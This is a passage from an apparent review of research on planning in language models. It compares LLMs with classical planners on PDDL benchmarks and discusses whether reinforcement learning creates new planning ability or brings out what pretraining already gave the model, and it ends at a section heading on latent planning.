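Sutton's criticism of existing world models supports the same conclusion. In the talk that Hu reports, he calls it extremely narrow to treat a world model as a low-level physics simulator, and says a proper one should answer questions like "If I take this job, will I be happy?" Human text contains a great deal about jobs and happiness, which a model of two rooms and a door leaves out entirely. Sutton nevertheless regards LeCun as an ally, and in an interview published by Jin (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, he includes LeCun's company among those working on learning from experience.

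### Whether a language model can be an agent at all

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, base their objection on a theory of living things. They hold that a system is an autonomous agent only if it meets three conditions:

- **Individuality:** It produces or sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** Its own activity determines what is good or bad for it.
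- **Interactional asymmetry:** It is the source of its interaction with its surroundings, which it regulates according to its own norms.

A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane and the chemistry that keeps it alive, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad, and it moves accordingly. But when a nurse turns a hospital patient over in bed, the patient may benefit from the movement but isn't the one acting.

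ChatGPT fails the first condition because people build and maintain it. It fails the second because its training objective comes from outside and nothing is at stake for it when it performs badly. Barandiaran and Almendros think it fails the third only in part. A model responds to prompts, but in a harness where it writes some of its own prompts, it initiates more of what happens. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", whose output has the structure of purposeful writing without a purpose of its own.

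This objection still applies to language models trained with reinforcement learning, since people choose the reward. The same is true of LeCun's design, where someone supplies the image of the goal, and Silver and Sutton's, where the reward depends on what the user wants, so the objection gives no reason to prefer either design to a language model. It also has little bearing on planning ability. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every Blocksworld task in PlanBench, though it doesn't sustain itself or have norms of its own.

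Barandiaran and Almendros draw one practical conclusion, that a language model never realizes it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. This described many models in 2024 reasonably well, but reasoning models now often correct themselves unprompted. The claim that a model's goals come from outside still stands, and it matters when asking what a model wants or is responsible for. Barandiaran and Almendros leave it to experiments to determine whether language models can at least behave as if they were agents.

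## Do models now find valid plans without outside help?

Kambhampati and colleagues argued that nothing inside a language model ensures that its plans are valid, so an outside program has to find or check them. Those who favor tools, demonstrations or rewards all assume that a capable enough model can plan on its own. One way to test that assumption is to give models and classical planners the same new tasks, let the models use no tools, and check every plan with a program.

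### Models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues first published such a comparison in November 2025 and have since added newer models. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, so it is unlikely that any model had seen the answers. Many tasks were large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

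Each prompt contained the PDDL domain and task files, solved examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The model had one attempt, and the verifier VAL checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. It had won the competition's track for planners that may return valid plans of any length. GPT-5 solved 205 tasks, about as many as LAMA (204), a planner often used for comparison. The older GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

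Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name in the files with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 of these obfuscated tasks and GPT-5 solved 152, but GPT-4.1 solved none. Scorpion Maidu has only one column in the table because new names don't affect it.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
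| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |

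The models did best where a plan repeats one routine many times, such as making a sandwich and serving it to a child. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about half as many Rovers tasks as Scorpion Maidu, and it also trailed on Sokoban and Miconic. In Sokoban, one bad push can make the task impossible, so a planner has to look further ahead. The Miconic result is more surprising, because the elevator can always succeed by carrying passengers to their floors one at a time. But a task can have 470 passengers and a plan of more than a thousand steps, and one mistake makes the whole plan invalid.

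Gemini's overall lead of 11 tasks is too small to mean much. Its previous version, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 35 ordinary Blocksworld tasks but 39 obfuscated ones, which suggests that chance can shift a domain's score by several tasks. Corrêa and colleagues also ran a third planner, DecStar, and choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. The best models have therefore roughly caught up with classical planners on these tasks, which refutes the general claim that language models can't find valid plans by themselves.

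### Recognizing a disguised domain

Obfuscation replaces the names in a task with random ones but keeps its structure, so a model may still recognize a familiar puzzle. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

Recognizing a domain can help a model recall a method for it. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table first and then built the goal towers. But recognition can't explain most of the obfuscated results. With obfuscation, the number of tasks Gemini solved fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. If success depended on recognizing the domain, the loss should have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognize.

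This evidence is incomplete because Google's public interface shows only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so the model may have recognized a domain without the summary mentioning it (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*).

Models also need less reasoning when names are meaningful. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Renaming reduced success more in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), which tested a model on small Blocksworld tasks with solutions of at most 12 steps. As more terms were renamed, the model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40%, and it wrote more malformed or impossible actions. The drop may have been larger because the test limited output to 2,048 tokens, which left little room to work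 through unfamiliar terms.

### Counting squares in a corridor

The puzzles in *SokoBench*, from January 2026, look far easier than these. Each has a player, a box and a goal in a straight corridor, and the player only has to walk to the box and push it to the goal. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B did much worse once the solution took more than about 25 moves, and they failed almost completely on the longest corridors, which had up to 100 squares.

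The strategy is trivial, but the model has to read the corridor from a drawing made of keyboard characters and write exactly the right number of moves. *SokoBench* attributes most of the failures to miscounting. Even a small chance of losing count at each square adds up over a long corridor. Some models also repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 32,768-token limit.

An outside planner helped only modestly when GPT-5-mini wrote the task files for it. The files had syntax errors in just 7 of 320 runs. In most of the other failures, the planner correctly solved the puzzle in the file, but the file described the wrong puzzle, often because the model had got the length of the corridor wrong.

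The results are therefore better evidence about how well models count than about how well they plan. Corrêa and colleagues' PDDL files list every square and its neighbors, so a model doesn't have to count characters in a drawing. An agent that sees the corridor again after each push doesn't have to count either. But counting errors matter whenever a model has to write a complete plan from a description it may misread.

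### Planning from pictures

Newer models have similar trouble when the description is a picture. *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to PlanBench, tested models on 699 questions about images. Of these, 230 required a plan, such as a route or an order for rearranging objects. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks matched human judgments on all 200 answers that people checked.

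Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max got 81.7% of the planning questions right, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 both scored 63.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had narrowly beaten the best classical planner on written descriptions, scored only 43.9%. It got 39.8% of the questions about spatial layout right, so many of its planning errors may have come from misreading the image. Scores also varied by type of problem. Kimi K3 did well on most kinds of planning but scored only 10% on rearranging objects.

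### One route or every route

Finding a plan requires only one route to the goal, but showing that a goal is out of reach requires ruling out every route. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that models differ in how well they do these two kinds of reasoning. They used ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark with 1,040 questions of eight types. Some questions are about single steps, such as what the next state will be, and others are about everything that could happen, such as which actions can ever become possible.

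Huang and colleagues looked for the simplest set of underlying abilities that would explain which questions each model got right. The best explanation had two abilities, combined as

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),  where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are how much of each a question requires. Because the two factors are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the factors are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 18%.

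The first ability is judging individual actions and their immediate results. The second is working out what is reachable and what every successful plan must pass through. In the Qwen3.5 family, the estimated effect of model size was 4.34 on the first ability and 0.07 on the second. Writing a chain of thought improved only the first. The table shows Qwen3.5-27B's results with a chain of thought, both with and without correct information about the reachable states in the prompt.

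| Question | Chain of thought | With reachable states given |
|---|---|---|
| Is this plan valid? | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| What will the next state be? | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| Which actions are possible now? | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| What can ever become true? | 56.9% | 70.0% |
| What must every plan achieve on the way? | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Which actions can ever become possible? | 6.9% | 10.0% |

The extra information helped a lot with only one of the last three questions, so a missing list of states doesn't fully explain the weakness. When Huang and colleagues had the model write a program to list the states, its score on the question of what can ever become true fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly or listed the wrong states. Whenever the program produced the right list, the final answer was correct. As in *SokoBench*, the weak point was turning the problem into a correct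 formal description.

These results are compatible with Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, nearly all of which require one valid plan rather than proof that no plan exists. Poor judgment of what is reachable would matter more when a model has to recognize an impossible request or avoid a dead end, which may partly explain why models still trail on Sokoban. However, the largest models Huang and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether leading models share this weakness.

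### Checking a long plan

Qwen3.5-27B's score of 93.1% on judging plans also counts against the old claim that models can't check plans. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied when a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn from short plans to check much longer ones. They proved that the answer depends on the domain.

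Suppose a robot can pick up a block only when its hand is empty and put one down only when its hand is full. If the hand starts empty, a network can work out whether it is full by counting pick-ups and put-downs. The hand is full if there has been one more pick-up than put-down. Transformers can learn to count in this way, so they can learn to check long plans in any domain where every listed effect of an action actually changes the state. Many standard planning domains are like this.

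If a lamp has an "on" button and an "off" button, and either can be pressed at any time, counting presses no longer works. After three presses of "on" and one of "off", the lamp is off only if "off" came last. Sarrof and colleagues show that in some domains of this kind, a transformer isn't expected to learn a method that works for plans of any length. Their theory covers networks that give a verdict immediately after reading a plan. A reasoning model can write down the lamp's state after each press, which makes the task easier. Even so, a model that checks plans well in one domain may not do so in another.

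### Shortest plans

In their comparison, Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success. Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro also finds the shortest plan in Blocksworld. In the smallest task of one series, the goal was to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks lay on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16. Lifting each of these ten blocks and putting it on the table takes two actions, and moving block 3 onto block 16 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 actions.

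They made the tasks harder in four ways and compared Gemini with LAMA, which had 60 seconds per task.

| What made the tasks harder | Tasks | Gemini: valid plans | Gemini: shortest plans | LAMA: valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taller towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| More towers, each with one goal block | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Taller towers, more towers and more goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| More towers, each with two goal blocks | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

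On these Blocksworld tasks, Gemini's longest valid plan had 1,122 steps, although 860 would have been enough. Its longest plan with no more steps than necessary had 788. Gemini did about equally well on two of these series when Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the tasks as abstract puzzles about nodes and links, so it wasn't relying on familiar words about blocks. When it failed, it often failed completely, as when it wrote 16 steps for a task that needed 1,614.

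But most of these tasks have a simple solution: uncover each goal block in turn, then stack them in order. Gemini used about 47 tokens of reasoning per step, which suggests that it was following this procedure rather than comparing many plans. When two goal blocks shared a tower, the shortest plan required interleaving the work on different towers, and Gemini usually missed it. With 12 such towers, it found a plan of 182 steps when 152 would have been enough, though LAMA's plan took 260. The results show that a model can carry out a good method for hundreds of steps, but not that it can generally find the shortest plan. The time limit also makes the comparison with classical planners less informative, since Corrêa and colleagues allowed them 30 times as long.

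### Heuristics with proofs

A model can help guarantee a shortest plan by writing part of a planner. The search algorithm A* returns a shortest plan if its heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates how many actions are still needed. An overestimate could make A* return a longer plan before it has explored the best route.

Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write heuristics and prove them admissible in the proof language Lean. A direct proof would have to consider every plan from every state. GPT-5.6 Sol instead proved two simpler properties of each heuristic h:

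h(s) = 0 for every goal state s

h(s) ≤ 1 + h(s′) whenever one action leads from s to s′

The second property means the estimate can fall by at most 1 per action. A plan with n actions ends in a goal state, where the estimate is 0, so the estimate was at most n at the start.

For the elevator domain, the model's heuristic was

h = 2W + R + F

W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number riding, and F is the number of other floors the elevator still has to visit. A waiting passenger needs two actions, getting in and getting out, and a riding passenger needs one. Suppose the elevator is on floor 1, one passenger is waiting on floor 3 to go to floor 5, and another is already riding to floor 5. Then h = 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The shortest plan also has five actions: go to floor 3, let the passenger in, go to floor 5, and let each passenger out.

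Pereira and colleagues tested the heuristics on 900 tasks from ten competition domains, some with 57 times as many objects as the training tasks. LeanPlan found guaranteed shortest plans for 281 tasks, while Scorpion, a leading planner for shortest plans, solved 221. On 270 tasks from three previously unpublished domains, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion 51. Both left most tasks unsolved because guaranteeing a shortest plan is usually much harder than finding a valid one.

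In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) get the same guarantee without a new proof for each domain. They had the model Kimi K2.5 write programs that keep a few facts from a task and ignore the rest. The simplified task never needs more actions than the full one, so its solution length is an admissible estimate. A poor choice of facts slows the search but can't lead to a longer plan. These programs matched or beat the best standard methods in four of seven domains.

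### What outside programs still add

Even the best model in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison failed 115 of 360 tasks, so its plans are still worth checking.

Classical planners also need far less computing power. They ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically finished within seconds when they succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialized processors, and it solved fewer tasks.

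Having a model write a heuristic once for each domain avoids most of this cost. On Corrêa's online *leaderboard*, a simple planner guided by GPT-5's heuristics solved 450 of 720 tasks (about 63%) from the same eight domains, while Fast Downward Stone Soup, a strong classical planner, solved 448. GPT-5 had solved 57% when it wrote the plans itself, though on a different set of tasks. Jendrik Seipp, who worked on these comparisons and on LeanPlan, argued in a 2026 talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* that it is still rarely best to use a language model as the planner, because having it build parts of a planner is faster and cheaper.

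This approach suits people who have many tasks in one well-described domain. For a single request in ordinary English, a model that plans directly is more convenient, because writing and checking a formal description may take more effort than the plan is worth.

Even experts make mistakes in formal descriptions. LeanPlan checks that each task meets the assumptions behind its proofs, and this check found an error in the competition's training tasks. A Floortile file placed a robot on a tile that it also listed as clear, so a planner could have moved a second robot onto the same tile and returned a plan that was valid according to the file but physically impossible.

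## Does further training create planning ability or bring out what was there?

Models became much better at writing valid plans once developers used rewards to train them to reason, but the improvement has two possible explanations. Further training may only make a model more likely to produce plans that it could already produce occasionally after pretraining. In that case pretraining limits how well the model can plan, and developers who want better planners should mostly improve the pretraining data. Alternatively, further training may create new abilities, in which case a model with enough practice could learn to plan in ways that pretraining never taught it.

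### Planning as finding a path

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as finding a path through a graph. Each node is a state, such as an arrangement of blocks, and an arrow joins two nodes if a single action leads from one to the other. The model reads the start and the goal, then writes the nodes of a path one at a time.

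Their main assumption is that the model's choice of the next node depends only on the goal g and the present node j. They prove that imitation then converges to

P(k | g, j) = N(g, j, k) / Σₖ′ N(g, j, k′)

where N(g, j, k) is the number of times the training paths toward g go from j to k. In other words, the model learns how often each step occurs in the demonstrations. The table shows invented counts for the three-block task, where C starts on A and the goal is a tower of A on B on C.

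| First move | Times in the demonstrations | Probability after imitation | Moves still needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| B onto C | 12 | 60% | 4 |
| C to the table | 6 | 30% | 2 |
| C onto B | 2 | 10% | 3 |

All 20 demonstrations reach the goal, but the model gives the worst first move the highest probability because most of the demonstrators chose it. If a state never occurs in the demonstrations for a goal, all its counts for that goal are zero and the theorem allows any probabilities. The model also doesn't learn to join paths, so it may be trained on a path from X to Y and another from Y to Z without learning that Z can be reached from X.

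Wang and colleagues tested the theory on a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Their tests used a random graph with 100 nodes and the graph of Blocksworld states. After imitation training, the model gave little weight to some legal moves in Blocksworld, especially those rare in the training paths.

A leading model has many more layers and can write out its reasoning, so its next step can depend on much more than the current state and the goal. The theorem therefore explains one way imitation can fail, but it doesn't rule out large models learning to plan from demonstrations.

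### What rewards add to imitation

The same paper compares imitation with the policy gradient, the basic method behind GRPO. If the reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 for any other, the model learns only from correct paths. The loss on those paths is the same as in imitation, so the model is trained to imitate the correct paths it generated itself.

The gain therefore comes from exploration. When the model happens to find a correct path that wasn't in the demonstrations, that path becomes training data, and the improved model can then find others. In the experiments, further imitation of the same demonstrations lowered accuracy on new pairs of start and goal, while the policy gradient raised it. On this account, rewards can teach a model new paths only if it sometimes tries them.

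Exploration also tends to shrink. Let u be the distribution that gives every valid next node the same probability, and let pₜ be the model's distribution at training step t. Wang and colleagues prove that once the model makes only valid moves,

E[ D(u ‖ pₜ₊₁) ] ≥ D(u ‖ pₜ)

so on average its choices never become more even. For example, suppose two first moves always lead to the goal and the model chooses each half the time. If it happens to try one of them, training makes that move more likely, so the model tries it more often and reinforces it again. The other move is just as good, but nothing restores the balance. In the experiments, the model ended up writing a single path for each pair, even over 100 attempts. Accuracy on new pairs fell as this happened, although accuracy on the training pairs stayed at 100%.

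A common remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. At the end of training, each next node k then has a probability that is either zero or proportional to

q₀(k) × exp( v(k) / λ )

Here q₀(k) is the starting probability of k, v(k) is the chance that an attempt continuing with k succeeds, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a move that always succeeds starts at 1%, and the alternatives always fail. With λ = 0.1 the good move ends up at 99.6%, but with λ = 0.5 it reaches only 7%. The same penalty that preserves variety in a good starting model therefore limits how much a bad one learns.

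Q-learning, an older form of reinforcement learning, can avoid this trade-off. It trains the model's score for each action to match the reward that follows plus the best score available in the next state. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only complete, valid paths, accuracy fell to nearly zero because the scores no longer distinguished between moves. They then gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for each impossible move. With these rewards, the score for a next node tends toward 1 if the move is possible and the goal can be reached from there, 0 if only one of these is true, and −1 if neither is.

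All useful moves end up with the same score, so the model keeps several routes. It did clearly better on new pairs than with the policy gradient. However, the method needs a program that recognizes impossible moves, and the model has to keep trying every move. The scores also don't favor short plans. In Blocksworld, for example, every move can be undone, so even "B onto C" would get a score of 1 as a first move.

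### Controlling what a model learns first

Nobody outside the companies that build large models knows exactly what text they were trained on, so it is hard to tell whether further training created an ability or the model already had it. Men and colleagues therefore trained language models from scratch on invented worlds of alchemy, farming and electronics. An agent must combine given materials into a target item over several turns. Short tasks take up to 5 steps, medium ones 6 to 8, and long ones 9 to 20.

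Some models learned to write out, before each action, which ingredients they needed and which they still lacked. They succeeded in 98.9% of attempts at short tasks, compared with 89.5% for models that learned only to name the next action. The gap grew to 39 percentage points on medium-length tasks and 46 on long ones. The models that only named actions learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower success rate.

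Knowing the individual steps was not enough to solve long tasks. A model trained only on short tasks solved 93% of new short tasks in at least one of eight attempts, but none of the long ones. Adding all the medium-length tasks to its training raised the figure for long tasks to only 2.7%. It rose to 11.5% when the training also included 5% of the available long examples, and to 78.5% when it included half of them.

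Later training could not fully repair the damage from poor examples, in which the agent picks materials without reasoning and gets nothing useful. The table shows average success over all worlds and lengths. Men and colleagues used only alchemy tasks for the further training. The teacher for on-policy distillation had learned from perfect examples.

| Pretraining examples | No further training | GRPO on short tasks | GRPO on long tasks | On-policy distillation on long tasks |
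|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| Half poor | 26.1% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| Two-thirds poor | 15.2% | 22.6% | 13.6% | 33.8% |

When pretraining was good, further training was unnecessary. When half the examples were poor, both methods worked. When two-thirds were poor, GRPO failed on long tasks because the model almost never succeeded and so had almost nothing to learn from, while the teacher could still guide it. But none of the models that had learned from poor examples came close to 79%.

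The models mostly gained a better way of reasoning. When half the examples were poor, distillation on middle-length alchemy tasks still raised success on middle-length electronics tasks from 5% to 26%, although electronics uses different recipes. Training was much worse at replacing knowledge. The student's success on middle-length alchemy tasks rose from 13% to 42% when the teacher used the student's own recipes, but fell to 6% when the teacher used different, equally good ones. These results support the view that further training selects among behaviors the model already has, at least in training runs this short.

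### Counting many attempts

Researchers can't rebuild the pretraining of a large model in this way, so they usually compare it before and after reinforcement learning. The model before this training is called the base model. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If its chance of solving problem i in one attempt is pᵢ, then pass@k is the average over all problems of

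1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set. After training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

If it gets only one attempt, the trained model is far more useful than it was before further training, but it has lost the ability to solve 40% of the problems.

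*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but their base models caught up and then overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. This narrowing of the range of problems solved fits the loss of diversity in Wang and colleagues' theory.

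The base models also gave high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote, which suggests that they could already produce them. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger teacher outperformed its base model regardless of how many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues concluded that demonstrations can extend what a model is able to solve, but that the reinforcement learning in use at the time did not.

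One objection is that a base model may get some answers by luck. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a base model that solved every problem in a set of probability problems when given 8,192 attempts at each. The set had only 30 different answers, so random guessing among them would solve about 99% of the problems within 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of these problems. The results were similar for programming, where it is very hard to guess a program that passes a set of tests.

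Dragoi and colleagues propose counting the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. On five kinds of unfamiliar mathematics problem, the base model solved 15% of the problems at least one time in five, and training with GRPO raised this to 23%. The share solved at least four times in five rose more, from 1% to 12%.

Which measure matters depends on how people use the model. A high pass@256 is valuable if a verifier can pick out a single valid plan from 256 attempts. Pass@1 matters more for an agent about to delete a file, because it needs to be right the first time.

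### A few different decisions

Newer studies have checked whether the base model could already solve the problems that a model gains through training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model went from wrong to right on 29 school mathematics problems, all of which its base model solved within 64 attempts. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026) reports four similar comparisons. In each, the trained model gained 11 to 68 correct answers, all of which the base model could produce within 200 attempts, but lost 6 to 24 that it had previously got right. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that such losses fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves, in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts.

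Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where training changes a solution. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model solve 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. At each token, they compared the base model's first choice with that of its trained version, and used the trained model's token whenever the two differed.

When the trained model supplied only 4% of the tokens, the base model's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, almost the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised accuracy to 13.2%, so the tokens it supplied later contributed more. In one problem, the base model overlooked that two groups of solutions overlapped, but with the trained model's tokens it checked for the overlap.

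The mixture also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. This is strong evidence that the base model could already carry out most of the reasoning and needed help with only a few decisions. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether those decisions were new to the base model, and a model can fail at planning because it gets just a few decisions wrong.

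### Solutions the base model never found

A language model gives every possible token some probability, so it could in principle produce any solution. The practical question is whether training can make it reliably find solutions that the base model would almost never find.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) show in *RL Grokking Recipe* that further training can create planning ability. They used puzzles that required the model to write a program for a factory that sorts robots by their colored tape. The researchers invented both the programming language and the puzzles, so the model couldn't have seen either in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO didn't help, because every attempt earned the same reward of zero.

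Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for each test its program passed. It still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely, but that was enough for them to switch to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 more training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Before training, the model had failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below 0.03%. That makes it hard to describe the result as "bringing out" an ability the model already had. In tests on a different kind of programming problem, though, training carried over much better to harder versions and new combinations of skills than to problems that needed a new strategy.

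Long training seems to matter in less extreme cases too. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites evidence that training can at first favor common solutions and only later make rare ones more likely.

A few demonstrations can also provide the first successes. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave five models up to 256 attempts at each mathematics problem to find the problems at the edge of each model's ability. They then trained each model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, applied GRPO, and repeated the process for three rounds. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points on average, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. The gain required very few teacher solutions, but these gave the models new material, so it isn't evidence that rewards alone create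 ability.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explain why studies disagree. They pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems of various lengths. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses. On problems of the lengths used in pretraining, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training with GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 on those problems and on even longer ones. Yue and colleagues mostly tested familiar kinds of mathematics and programming, where a base model has less left to learn.

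Some relevant pretraining was still necessary. In another experiment, the models practiced on problems set in an unfamiliar context. The practice failed when that context made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data but worked at 1%, even though the pretraining examples in that context had only two operations and the hardest test problems had twenty.

### Agents that have to take several steps

An agent that uses tools might gain more from training, because one step can depend on the result of another. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using questions such as what nationality a film's director is, where the agent has to find the director's name before searching for the nationality. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 200 questions and another on expert demonstrations for the same questions.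 Each model then had 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

The base model solved 77 questions, the model trained on demonstrations 73, and the model trained with GRPO 81. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the agent new capabilities. But the GRPO model solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be chance. On mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, it gained three and lost three. Its advantage over the model trained on demonstrations is more convincing, since it solved nine questions that the other model missed and missed only one that the other solved. Even for this advantage, GRPO seems to have worked mainly by favoring strategies the base model already had.

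Pass@k becomes harder to interpret as tasks get longer. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the model gets each one right 70% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It would complete the task in 0.08% of attempts, and its pass@8 would be 0.6%. If training raised its accuracy per step to 95%, pass@8 would rise to 97%. This would look like a new ability, although the model could already do every step. Men and colleagues likewise don't take the higher pass@k after training in their own results as proof of a higher ceiling, because the pretraining data may already have contained the right trajectories.

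*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each step when the steps are tested separately. If both are high, reinforcement learning can make the model produce those solutions more reliably. If the model can perform each step but rarely combines them, training has to teach it to combine them. If it can't perform some of the steps, it probably needs examples of them first.

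Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small models. Some of the models could perform every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps was enough to make the same training work well. This test would be harder to apply to a task like repairing a large program, because the work can be divided into steps in many ways, and a model might fail a test of one step but still solve the whole problem another way.

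## Does what a model knows govern what it does?

A model can store a fact without recalling it, perform every step of a task without combining the steps into a solution, or have the right information available and act against it. Researchers study this by looking at a network's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read something from the activations, such as an agent's position on a map. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not be using it.

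A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on doesn't need to plan, even though its output is easy to predict many tokens ahead. To find out whether information in a model's activations steers its behavior, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reports only the first kind of test. The researchers compressed activations into short codes and measured how much the codes for different parts of a text had in common. When a task required looking far ahead, the model's activations before it began to write contained information about tokens well beyond the next one. They also contained information about correct continuations that the model didn't write. A model that compares several options would show this pattern, but so might one that stores the alternatives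 without using them.

### Planning that never appears in the text

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard. They define latent planning as planning that happens inside the network, without appearing in its output. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that has two effects:

1. **Forward planning:** It causes the model to write that word at some point after the next token.
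2. **Backward planning:** It causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word.

When a model reads "Texas" in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This meets the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. In "She is an accountant", by contrast, "an" is right only because "accountant" follows it.

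Only the second condition resembles planning with blocks, where the right first move makes sense only because of the moves that follow.

### The rhyming experiment

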